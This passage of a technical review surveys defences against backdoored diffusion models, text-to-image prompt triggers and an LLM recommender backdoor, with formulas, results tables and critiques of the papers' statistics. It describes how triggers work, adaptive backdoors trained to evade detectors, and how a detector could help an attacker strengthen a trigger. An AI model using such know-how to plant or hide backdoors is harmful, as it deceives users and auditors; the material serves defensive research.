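Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in the real trigger. With a BadDiffusion backdoor, the average estimate for that pixel is about 0.25, half the trigger's value, so the loss is close to zero. A clean network should estimate roughly the full value, 0.5, because its whole input at this step is noise, so the same pattern has a higher loss.

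An and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection when they tried values between 0 and 1 on some of their models. Mo and colleagues call it a compromise between TrojDiff, where the correct value is 0, and BadDiffusion, for which they give 1. But BadDiffusion's formula gives about 0.503 at the first denoising step with the usual noise schedule, so 0.5 is right for BadDiffusion but not for TrojDiff.

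The search returns some pattern even for a clean model, so Elijah needs a second stage to decide whether the pattern is a trigger. It generates 16 pictures from noise with the pattern added and measures the average distance between pairs. It also measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, which shows how noisy the pictures are. A backdoored model should produce the same picture each time, with little noise, so both numbers are low. A clean model was not trained on noise with this shift and tends to produce varied, poor pictures.

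An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, using CIFAR-10 and pictures of faces. When they trained the detector on clean models and models backdoored by other attacks, its accuracy was 98.4% for TrojDiff and 100% for the other two. They also used clean models alone to set a limit for the distance between pictures, allowing 5% false positives. Accuracy then fell to 92.0% for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and was 100% in the other tests.

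### Removing the backdoor by retraining

A user who wants to keep a flagged model can retrain it. Elijah makes a frozen copy of the network, then trains the original so that its output for noise containing the recovered pattern matches the copy's output for the same noise without the pattern. A second loss term keeps the original's estimates for ordinary noise unchanged.

These two terms disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues solved this by adding ordinary training on 10% of the original pictures. The same number of pictures generated by the backdoored model worked just as well, so the defender needs no real data.

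With all three terms, the attack success rate fell to zero in most models and by 96% in the score-based ones. An and colleagues report that the FID rose by only 3% on average, but this average includes latent diffusion models whose FID improved by 31%. In the other six groups of models, the FID rose by 8.5% on average and by 17% at worst.

The Elijah paper tested attackers who knew how the defence worked and trained their backdoors to avoid it. These backdoors failed to produce the target, because the attack depends on the same shift in the noise estimates that Elijah looks for.

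### TERD and two samples of noise

Elijah has to assume a value for $\lambda$. In TERD (2024), Mo and colleagues removed this assumption by adding the same candidate trigger to two samples of noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. If the network has a backdoor and the candidate is right, its estimates are $\epsilon_1+d_t r$ and $\epsilon_2+d_t r$. Subtracting each sample's own noise leaves $d_t r$ both times, so the two remainders are equal whatever $d_t$ is. The search minimises the difference between them:

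$$L(r)=\left\|\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)},t)-\epsilon_1\right)-\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)},t)-\epsilon_2\right)\right\|-\kappa\,\|r\|$$

The last term, with a small weight $\kappa$, rewards larger patterns. Without it, the search could settle on a pattern of zeros, which would also make the difference small. Elijah's loss has no such term, so its search could also settle on zeros.

In the common form of the noise attacks, the noisy image $x_t$ contains some of the target, which the defender does not know. TERD therefore first estimates a rough trigger from the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost no weight, using random noise in place of the unknown target. To refine this trigger, TERD generates a picture from it in ten steps and uses the picture as the target. If the trigger is roughly right, the picture resembles the real target, which helps TERD improve the trigger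 further.

On CIFAR-10, the recovered patterns were an average distance of 18.3 from the real triggers, compared with 21.9 when Mo and colleagues used only the first stage's method and 23.6 when they used only the second's.

### Comparing the recovered noise with ordinary noise

TERD examines the recovered trigger instead of the pictures. Mo and colleagues expect the search to end close to zero in a clean model, so they measure how much the recovered trigger would change the noise. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

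$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

This is the average, over samples from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the sample is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

For a single pixel, let $p$ be noise with a mean of $d$ and $q$ ordinary noise with a mean of 0, both with a variance of 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then

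$$\frac{x^2-(x-d)^2}{2}=dx-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

The average of $x$ under $p$ is $d$, so the divergence is $d^2 - d^2/2 = d^2/2$. A shift of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125, and a shift of 1 gives 0.5.

TERD calculates the divergence at each pixel, then takes the mean and variance over the picture. A trigger that covers the whole picture gives a high mean. A 10-by-10-pixel patch in a 32-by-32 picture affects only about 10% of the pixels, so it has less effect on the mean, but it makes the values uneven, which raises the variance. If the defender has only clean models for comparison, TERD flags a model when either its mean or its variance is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models.

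The recovered trigger also lets a service check noise that someone else supplies, though a service that draws its own noise does not need this check. TERD calculates whether the noise is more likely under the ordinary distribution or the shifted one. If the trigger shifts a 10-by-10 patch by 0.5 in all three colour channels, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would be misclassified. In the tests, TERD classified all the noise samples correctly, in under 0.003 seconds each.

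TERD also classified every model correctly. Mo and colleagues tested it on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models for each attack on CIFAR-10. They then applied the same detector to larger pictures of faces, and it made no errors. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card, while training the models from scratch took 30 to 54 hours.

Elijah did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. It found 51.7% of the BadDiffusion models. For TrojDiff it flagged every model, including all the clean ones, and for VillanDiffusion it found 62.3% of the backdoors but flagged 97% of the clean models. The detector's training may explain part of this, because its backdoored examples all used one combination of trigger and target. But Elijah also did badly with thresholds set from clean models alone, finding between 21.6% and 58.3% of the backdoors.

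### Diff-Cleanse and pruning

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searched for a pattern that makes the finished pictures as similar as possible, as measured with an existing image encoder. It made no assumption about the noise estimates. The search accommodates TrojDiff's class targets, such as horses, where the triggered pictures resemble each other but are not identical.

Clean models also have patterns that reduce variety, but the resulting pictures usually make no sense to a person and may be pure noise or completely black. The search therefore penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is too high or too low for a real image. Diff-Cleanse flags the model if at least half of the pictures are close matches.

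It then removes the channels, or groups of neurons, that respond to the recovered trigger. Chou and colleagues had not tested this step on BadDiffusion. Jiang and colleagues found that removing 1% to 2% of the channels was usually enough. Brief retraining on a few real or generated pictures then restored the model's normal quality. When they removed individual weights instead of whole channels, the backdoor tended to return during retraining.

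They tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, with backdoors from the same three attacks used to test Elijah. They report nearly 100% detection and an attack success rate close to zero after pruning.

### PureDiffusion and a larger stop sign

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, extended Elijah's approach to multiple denoising steps, which requires the correct $\lambda$ for each step. They showed that for BadDiffusion, $\lambda$ depends on the noise schedule, not the trigger. A defender can therefore plant a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a copy of the suspect model. The amount of the known trigger in each estimate gives the $\lambda$ to use when searching for the unknown trigger.

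They compared the method with Elijah on CIFAR-10 models with BadDiffusion backdoors. In one test the trigger was a stop sign, first 14 and then 18 pixels wide, and the target was a hat. They counted how often each pattern made the model produce the hat:

| Pattern added to the noise | 14-pixel stop sign | 18-pixel stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's trigger | 87.5% | 75% |
| Recovered by Elijah | 50% | 0% |
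| Recovered by PureDiffusion | 87.5% | 68.75% |

All the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from 16 pictures. The gap between 75% and 68.75% would then be only one picture. Elijah's drop from eight pictures to none is too large to dismiss in this way, although each column seems to describe only one model.

An and colleagues had found that Elijah detected white squares of every size from 3 to 9 pixels. Their test used smaller and simpler triggers, so it did not reveal this failure.

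### The 2025 comparison

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) extends PureDiffusion to TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. It searches for the trigger over the first 50 denoising steps, then refines it with two noise samples, much as TERD does. It flags a model if the generated images are too similar or the KL divergence is too high.

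They tested all three attacks on CIFAR-10, using 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The usual triggers were those from the attack papers, such as a grey box and the small stop sign. The harder ones included warning signs and the large stop sign:

| Attack | Defence | Backdoors found: usual triggers | Backdoors found: harder triggers | False-positive rate: usual triggers | False-positive rate: harder triggers |
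|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 89.1% | 25.0% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 96.2% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 92.6% | 0% | 0% |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 43.2% | 15.9% | 12.8% | 17.2% |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 92.5% | 65.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion | 100% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 11.5% | 8.2% | 39.9% | 31.6% |
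| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 88.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 76.2% | 0% | 4.3% |

With the harder BadDiffusion triggers, Elijah flagged clean models twice as often as backdoored ones. TERD's results with the usual triggers were close to those in its own paper, but with the harder triggers it missed most of the BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion backdoors.

Truong and Le chose the harder triggers themselves, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. The false-positive rates are also odd. A clean model contains no trigger, so its result should not depend on the triggers used in other models. With 100 clean models, the rates should be whole percentages, but many are not. They may be averages over several runs, in which case a difference such as 3.9% against 13.8% could reflect variation between runs.

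Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD struggled to recover the small stop sign at a poisoning rate of about 10%, whereas Mo and colleagues had reported perfect detection at rates down to 2%. The first result is about recovery and the second is about detection. A recovered pattern can be strong enough to reveal a backdoor but not accurate enough to produce the target.

Two further experiments show why PureDiffusion uses two tests. When a backdoor had three target pictures, the similarity test found 52.5% of the backdoored models and the KL test found 97.1%. When the trigger resembled ordinary noise, the similarity test found 96.5% and the KL test found 23.7%. Used together, with a model flagged if either test was positive, they found at least 97% in both cases.

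The KL test can miss weak triggers because reducing a trigger to a tenth of its strength reduces $d^2/2$ to a hundredth. Mo and colleagues had tested TERD on weakened triggers and found that it missed some very weak TrojDiff triggers. They considered this a minor problem because such triggers also spoiled the model's normal pictures, which a user would notice.

PureDiffusion is also quick, taking about 40 seconds per search on a consumer graphics card. But an attacker could use it to improve a trigger, because in nearly half of the cases the recovered trigger produced the target more often than the original did.

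### Attacks outside the assumed family

All four methods assume that the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the starting noise, so they can miss a trigger that is a word in the prompt or, as in Gungnir, the style of the user's picture. The *BadBlocks* paper therefore treats defences against prompt triggers separately.

Prompt attacks can be harder to stop than Mo and colleagues suggest. They left these attacks out because, in their view, cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the pictures easily stops them. But BadT2I and EvilEdit do not change the text encoder, so cleaning it would not remove the backdoor, and a person who inspects pictures made from ordinary prompts will not see the target.

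A new attack may not fit these defences even if it puts its trigger in the starting noise. In TrojFlow, the network estimates a velocity instead of the noise, and for triggered noise this velocity contains the target as well as the trigger. Elijah, which searches for a multiple of the trigger alone, would therefore need a new formula. TERD's subtraction should in principle cancel both the target and the trigger, but the TERD trials did not include a flow-matching model, and the PureDiffusion trials did not include TrojFlow.

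The best published results for noise triggers are still PureDiffusion's, from February 2025. They were obtained on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and the method missed almost a quarter of the VillanDiffusion backdoors with harder triggers. TERD had perfect results on larger pictures, but only with the triggers used in the attack papers. No stronger noise-trigger defence from later in 2025 or from 2026 was found, although one may exist. Newer work such as *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) aims to detect triggered prompts instead.

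## Defence trials that look for triggered prompts

Researchers have built detectors that examine each prompt for triggers as the model processes it. These detectors cannot certify that a model is clean before anyone has typed the trigger, but they don't have to search through every possible word and phrase.

Most of the tests use equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt.

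### Attention maps that look alike

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these detectors. It averages the cross-attention maps for each token in a prompt over 50 denoising steps. The maps of a harmless prompt differ from word to word, but a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the target.

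Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ from their average:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\right\|$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map and $L$ is the number of tokens. The test flags a prompt if $F$ is below a threshold.

Suppose a picture has only two regions and the prompt only two words. Without a trigger, the maps might be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each is 0.57 away from their average, (0.5, 0.5), so $F$ is 0.57. If a trigger makes the maps (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), $F$ drops to 0.07.

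This test distinguished triggered prompts from harmless ones better for Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack than for VillanDiffusion. A second test, which also uses how the maps vary together, detected both attacks well. It uses a linear classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 harmless and 3,000 triggered prompts. But the triggered prompts came from these same two attacks, so the classifier might miss an attack that affects the maps differently.

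T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9%. This score combines the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags with the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger.

To find the trigger word, T2IShield splits a flagged prompt in half and generates a picture from the first half. If the result resembles the original picture, the trigger must be in that half, and the search continues there. Otherwise, it tries the second half. A prompt with 16 tokens needs between four and eight extra pictures. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield treats the alarm as false. This could wrongly clear a prompt whose trigger is a phrase, because the split may divide the phrase. The search had an F1 score of 86.4%.

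T2IShield then edits the model to remove the trigger's effect. This worked for 99% of the triggered prompts in which the search had found the trigger. Such editing is risky when the trigger is made of ordinary words. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues, a different group, applied an editing method called UCE to an EvilEdit model that drew a zebra for "beautiful dog". UCE broke the phrase's link to the zebra but did not restore its link to the dog. The attack success rate fell from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the FID on ordinary prompts rose from 36 to 112.

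Chew and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found that the cross-attention maps do not become alike when an attacker plants the backdoor by textual inversion. Their defence changes the prompt before the model receives it, for example from "beautiful car" to "beautiful automobile". This stopped the trigger from taking over the cross-attention in all the attacks they tested. However, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the method is poor at identifying prompts that contain a trigger.

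### The effect of each word on the neurons

NaviT2I (2025) comes from a group led by Zhai, who also led the work on the BadT2I attack. According to Li and colleagues in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, the method masks one token at a time and measures how much the network's activations change early in generation.

NaviT2I measures how much removing each token changes the activations, then adjusts for how much it changes the prompt's meaning. Without this adjustment, the measurement would be misleading. Removing "dog" from "the dog on the beach" changes the meaning far more than removing "the", so it should also change the activations more. An invisible character hardly alters the meaning, so it stands out if removing it has a large effect on the activations. NaviT2I sets its threshold using harmless prompts, and the token with the unusual score is the probable trigger.

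NaviT2I is quick because it uses only the early steps of image generation, but a backdoor may act later. In the *Backdoor Sentinel* tests, a backdoor planted with DreamBooth disturbed the model mainly in the middle and later steps, and NaviT2I's accuracy was 52.7%, hardly better than guessing.

### Strengthening and weakening the attention

SET, which Li and colleagues published in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* in April 2026, changes the cross-attention on purpose and measures the response. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax turns them into weights for the value vectors $V$:

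$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A factor above 1 gives the strongest token more weight, and a factor below 1 makes the weights more equal. SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. It records the mean squared difference between each scaled response and the normal one.

For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 in some region, and their values are also 1 and 0. The normal response is 0.73. It rises to almost 1 when $\lambda$ is 10 and falls to 0.55 when $\lambda$ is 0.2, which gives squared differences of 0.072 and 0.033. Now suppose the first token has a score of 5, so it dominates. The normal response is 0.99. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 makes almost no difference, but lowering it to 0.2 reduces the response to 0.73, a squared difference of 0.069. A dominant trigger could therefore be recognisable because its response barely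 changes when $\lambda$ is raised but changes much more when $\lambda$ is lowered.

Li and colleagues collected these responses for 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a small network to map them to points that lie close together. They then drew a sphere around most of the points. SET flags any prompt whose point lies outside the sphere. It needs no examples of triggered prompts because the sphere is based only on harmless ones.

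On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SET's AUC was at least 99.6 for the encoder attack, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I. It was 83.4 for EvilEdit and 92.9 for IBA, the attack that builds its trigger into natural sentences, but accuracy on these two was only about 65%. SET usually rated the IBA prompts as more suspicious than the harmless ones, but the sphere was the wrong size to separate them. A defender with no triggered prompts would not know how to correct the size.

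The results also depend heavily on the settings:

| Harmless prompts used for training | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8 | 54.9% |
| 800 | 61.8 | 63.7% |
| 1,000 (the usual setting) | 95.1 | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.5 | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.1 | 74.7% |

Li and colleagues suggest that too many examples make the harmless region too large. This does not explain why 1,200 examples were worse than 1,500, or why adding 200 would lower a good detector's AUC to below chance. The usual setting may just happen to suit these tests, and a defender could not find the best setting for another model without knowing its trigger.

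### Checking only the pictures

Customers of an online image service receive only images, and they cannot inspect attention maps or neurons if the provider keeps the model secret. UFID and BlackMirror suit these customers because they only require submitting more prompts and comparing the results.

UFID (2025) makes several variants of a prompt and generates a picture from each. It connects every pair of pictures in a graph and weights each connection by how similar the two pictures are. Small changes to a harmless prompt should produce more varied pictures, so UFID flags the prompt if the overall similarity is above a threshold, which it sets using a few harmless prompts.

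This works when the trigger replaces the whole picture but fails when a backdoor only turns dogs into cats, because the scenes with cats can be as varied as those with dogs. *BlackMirror* (Li and colleagues, March 2026) therefore compared the objects in the picture with those in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog with an umbrella on a beach" and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella, a beach and a tree. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times. Only objects that appear in at least half of these picture lists count. Compared with the prompt, the picture is missing the dog and has an unexpected cat and tree.

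To find out which of these differences come from a backdoor, BlackMirror generates five more pictures from versions of the prompt without some of the correctly drawn objects, such as the umbrella. It asks the vision-language model whether each picture contains a cat and converts the model's scores for the two possible answers, $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, into a probability:

$$s=\frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}}+e^{l_{\text{no}}}}$$

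For a missing object such as the dog, BlackMirror uses $1-s$. It averages the probabilities over the five pictures and flags the prompt if the average for any object is above 0.999. A prompt therefore passes even if the probability of a cat is 1 in four pictures and 0.99 in the fifth, because the average is 0.998. BlackMirror also runs similar checks for added patches and changed styles.

In eight tests, the defence detected an average of 95.4% of the triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of 15.1%. Without the extra pictures, the false-positive rate was 93%, so most differences between a prompt and its picture are unrelated to a backdoor.

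The text of BlackMirror gives false-positive rates below 5% for attacks that replace objects, but its results show 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. The tests also seem to have been small. Li and colleagues describe generating 200 prompts for each pair of original and target, but the scores for each attack are consistent with a test of only 50. For example, the 14.3% for BadT2I corresponds to 4 false alarms among 28 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be between about 6% and 32%.

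### Changes in the noise estimates

*Backdoor Sentinel*, published in February 2026, is for an auditor who has more information than a customer but less than the model's owner. The service provider keeps the weights secret and gives the auditor a log of the network's noise estimates. Wang and colleagues calculate how much the estimate changes from one step to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}\left(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\right)$$

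These changes follow a similar course for most harmless prompts, but a trigger causes sudden increases when the picture moves towards the attacker's target. The auditor uses 500 harmless prompts to calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the change at each step. A prompt is suspicious if its change at any monitored step exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$.

The method monitors about the first 30 of 50 steps, so each harmless prompt has about 30 chances to cause a false alarm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of harmless prompts would cause at least one. Wang and colleagues therefore vary $k_t$ from 2.5, at steps where harmless prompts differ most from each other, to 6, where they differ least.

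Detection accuracy was 96.2% for VillanDiffusion and between 91% and 94% for BadT2I's patches, but about 75% for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. The EvilEdit result may be better than it looks, because the trigger "beautiful dog" produced a zebra only 46.8% of the time. A detector that flagged exactly the prompts that produced a zebra would have an accuracy of about 73%.

Another problem is that none of the harmless prompts in this test mentioned dogs, so the detector may have reacted partly to dogs and not just to the trigger. That would make it look better than it is. SET's test on EvilEdit has a similar weakness, because all its triggered prompts mentioned cats, while its harmless ones had random subjects. Harmless prompts about ordinary dogs and cats would make both tests fairer.

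The harmless baseline must also match the user's settings. Many services let users choose how closely the picture follows the prompt, which changes the size of the noise estimates. When Wang and colleagues used a baseline from a different setting, detection became much less accurate. An auditor would therefore need a separate baseline for each setting.

### A repair limited to the affected steps

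An alarm from Backdoor Sentinel identifies the denoising steps at which the estimates changed abnormally, but not the trigger word. The provider can use this information to repair the model without finding the word.

A language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt, each containing the full original text and therefore the trigger. For each version, the provider generates one picture with the backdoored model and another with a reference model that responds normally to the prompt. The provider then trains the backdoored model to make normal noise estimates for the reference pictures. A second loss term makes its estimates for the two kinds of picture less alike, which disrupts the path to the target. The training covers only the part of the generation process where the detector found the disturbance.

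The repair took about three minutes on one A100 graphics card. Across four attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, it reduced the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. For BadT2I with a whole-sentence trigger, the same amount of training spread over all denoising steps left a success rate of 41.8%.

The repair hardly changed the average FID on ordinary prompts, which went from 42.9 to 42.4, because a large improvement for the DreamBooth model, from 54.8 to 35.1, offset worse results for the other three. FID got worse by 11% and 13% for the two BadT2I models and by 22% for EvilEdit. This damage was much smaller than the damage UCE did to EvilEdit.

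### Learning how harmless pictures develop

Li and colleagues introduced NDDL in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* in September 2026. It also follows the generation process but measures much more of it. At every step it summarises the cross-attention, the latent grid and the noise estimate. The summary $r_t$ includes how widely the attention is spread over the prompt's tokens and how sharply the latent grid has just changed direction.

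Li and colleagues train a small network on harmless prompts to predict the next summary from the current one and the step number. They then measure the prediction error for a new prompt:

$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\left\|r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ is the number of values in the summary. NDDL divides part of the generation process into short windows $W_i$ of five steps, averages the error in each and uses the largest average as the prompt's score:

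$$S(p)=\max_i \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}E_t$$

It flags the prompt if the score exceeds $\mu+m\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a separate set of harmless prompts. The defender chooses $m$ to balance missed triggers against false alarms.

Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $m$ is 3. The threshold is then 0.7. A prompt with window averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1 has a score of 1.1, so NDDL flags it. The average over the whole period would be 0.53, which is below the threshold, so NDDL would miss the short disturbance if it used that average instead.

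If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, as the threshold assumes, an $m$ of 3 would flag about one harmless prompt in 740. But the largest of several averages tends to take high values more often than a normally distributed score would, so the real rate could be higher.

Li and colleagues tested NDDL on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack:

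| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2% |
| Encoder attack (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 96.8% |

On Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a transformer, NDDL was tested only against the encoder attack and was 91.2% accurate. On PixArt-α, another transformer model, it was 92.3% accurate. NDDL therefore seems to work on newer designs, but with several times as many errors as on older ones.

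No single type of measurement was enough. With BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% using attention alone, 59.5% using the latent grid alone and 58.7% using the noise alone. Combining attention and the latent grid raised accuracy to 89.8%, and using all three raised it to 99%.

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces one word of a flagged prompt at a time and checks how far the score falls. It tries several replacements for each word, all with little meaning, such as "the" or "with", after discarding any that noticeably change the scores of harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, this identified every trigger token correctly in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole sentence as the trigger. The search can be slow, since a ten-word prompt with nine replacements per word would need 90 further runs.

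The closest competitor in these tests was STEDF, the detector from *STEDiff*. It checks for signs that a backdoor is concentrated in certain weights and for uneven effects across the denoising steps, so it needs full access to the model. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, its accuracy was 96.2% to 99.3% for four of the attacks and lowest, at 89.3%, for STEBA, the attack from the same paper.

### Access and added cost

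Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has the access that T2IShield, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL require, while a customer of an online service does not. The methods also differ in how much computing they add to each prompt and in what they provide besides an alarm:

| Method | Information needed | Added work to check a prompt | Finds the trigger word? | Repairs the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Analysis of the maps | Yes | Yes, with access to the weights |
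| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | About 7 network steps | Yes | No |
| SET | Attention scores and responses | About 25 network steps | No | No |
| UFID | Pictures | Usually four pictures, or 200 network steps | No | No |
| BlackMirror | Pictures | Five pictures and the use of two other models | No, but it names the suspicious object | No |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Noise estimates | Comparison of the estimates | No, but it finds the affected steps | Yes, with access to the weights |
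| NDDL | Attention, latent grid and noise estimates | Summaries and a small prediction network | Yes | No |

The figures for NaviT2I and UFID come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues in *Backdoor Sentinel*. NaviT2I needs more computation for longer prompts because it masks each token separately. The figure for SET is an estimate from its design, which applies five factors over five steps.

Wang and colleagues count 50 steps for T2IShield and an average of 8.3 for their own method, Backdoor Sentinel. The model has to run these steps anyway to make the picture, so neither method adds much computation. The difference matters if the service wants to stop a harmful picture early, because T2IShield needs the complete process, while Backdoor Sentinel can raise an alarm after a few steps. Backdoor Sentinel can clear a harmless prompt only after all the monitored steps.

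### Attacks that leave a different trace

All these detectors rely on a trigger changing something they measure. The mathematical arguments for SET and NDDL do not prove that it does. Li and colleagues show that for $\lambda$ near 1, the average response in SET grows as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$. Their theorem assumes that $\Gamma$ differs between harmless and triggered prompts, and concludes that the average responses differ too. It also applies only near 1, whereas SET uses factors up to 20, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not be accurate that far away.

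The argument for NDDL has a similar gap. Li and colleagues assume that the prediction error for a harmless prompt is at most $\eta$. If a trigger shifts a step by $\delta$, the error is at least $\delta-\eta$. This guarantees that the two cases can be told apart only if $\delta$ is greater than $2\eta$, so a small enough shift could look like ordinary prediction error.

The four researchers who built T2IShield also designed IBA, an attack meant to leave fewer traces in the model. In the SET tests, T2IShield, NaviT2I and UFID were each between 40% and 52% accurate against it, about the same as guessing.

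In at least two of these failures, the AUC shows that the method separated triggered prompts from harmless ones quite well but scored them the wrong way round. T2IShield's second test had an AUC of 5.5, so it rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious in about 94% of comparisons. UFID's AUC was 13.7. UFID relies on triggered pictures being unusually alike, but here they were apparently more varied than normal ones.

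SET flags unusual responses in any direction, which may explain its much higher AUC on IBA. NDDL has the same advantage in principle, but its trials did not include IBA. The trials of Backdoor Sentinel and BlackMirror did not include it either.

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues tested their method against backdoors trained to evade it. When they trained a model to keep its noise estimates steady, detection became less accurate, but the pictures also became much worse, with or without the trigger. When they confined BadT2I's backdoor to the steps that the detector does not monitor, the trigger never produced the target. These results suggest that hiding the trace either degrades the pictures or disables the backdoor, although the detector's own designers carried out all of these attacks.

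BlackMirror compares the generated image with the prompt and does not rely on the model's internal signals, so making those signals look normal does not help an attacker evade it. If a user asks for a dog and gets a cat, the mismatch is visible in the image. The comparison is less useful when the attacker's target fits the prompt, as when a user asks for a car and always gets a BMW.

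## Defence trials in recommenders

A shop that suspects a backdoor like BadRec's can search its item titles for the trigger. Ning and colleagues presented a detector for this, P-Scanner, in the same paper as the attack. It is a language model that reads one title at a time and outputs "Yes" if the title contains something that does not belong there. The shop then removes the flagged items from the candidate pool before the recommender selects from it.

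### How P-Scanner learns

The scanner needs examples of marked titles, but the defender does not know the trigger. Ning and colleagues therefore use a second language model to invent triggers.

For each clean title from Netflix, the training program draws a number from 0 to 2. If it draws 0, it leaves the title clean. If it draws 1, it picks one random token from LLaMA's vocabulary, and if it draws 2, it picks a string of three to six tokens. Random tokens are easy to spot, so the inventing model rewrites them to be more fluent, and the program then inserts the result into the title.

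The scanner trains on these titles, with "No" as the correct answer for the clean ones and "Yes" for the rest. At first it mostly gets raw random tokens, but the share of rewritten triggers rises during training.

The inventing model then learns from the scanner's mistakes. Its training minimises

$$\sum_i u_i\,\mathcal{L}(\bar t_i,\hat t_i)$$

where $\bar t_i$ is the random starting string, $\hat t_i$ is the rewritten trigger, and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is likely to turn the first into the second. The factor $u_i$ is 1 if the scanner gave the wrong answer and −1 if it gave the right one. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce triggers that the scanner missed and less likely to repeat those it caught. The two models take turns, so the scanner keeps getting harder examples.

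### The comparison with seven other defences

Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with seven alternatives:

- Random deletion removes three characters from each title.
- A safety instruction tells the recommender to pay attention to disturbances in the titles.
- ONION removes items whose titles become much more natural without one of their words.
- STRIP disturbs the user's history and checks whether the recommendation changes.
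- A paraphrase test rewords a title and flags the item if the recommendations change a lot.
- Chain-of-Scrutiny asks a language model to reason about whether the recommendation makes sense.
- Full paraphrasing rewords every title before the recommender receives it.

The table shows LLaRA's results with the Malayalam letter at the end of the title. The hit rate is how often LLaRA picks the right item when no title is marked.

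| Defence | LastFM: attack success | LastFM: hit rate | ML1M: attack success | ML1M: hit rate | STEAM: attack success | STEAM: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 47.4% | 99.5% | 43.9% |
| Random deletion | 75.2% | 12.6% | 74.2% | 15.9% | 82.7% | 25.7% |
| Safety instruction | 99.2% | 52.1% | 94.7% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| ONION | 91.0% | 44.6% | 92.6% | 46.3% | 73.9% | 32.5% |
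| STRIP | 45.9% | 45.5% | 85.1% | 47.4% | 78.4% | 44.2% |
| Paraphrase test | 96.7% | 37.7% | 96.8% | 45.3% | 82.0% | 36.0% |
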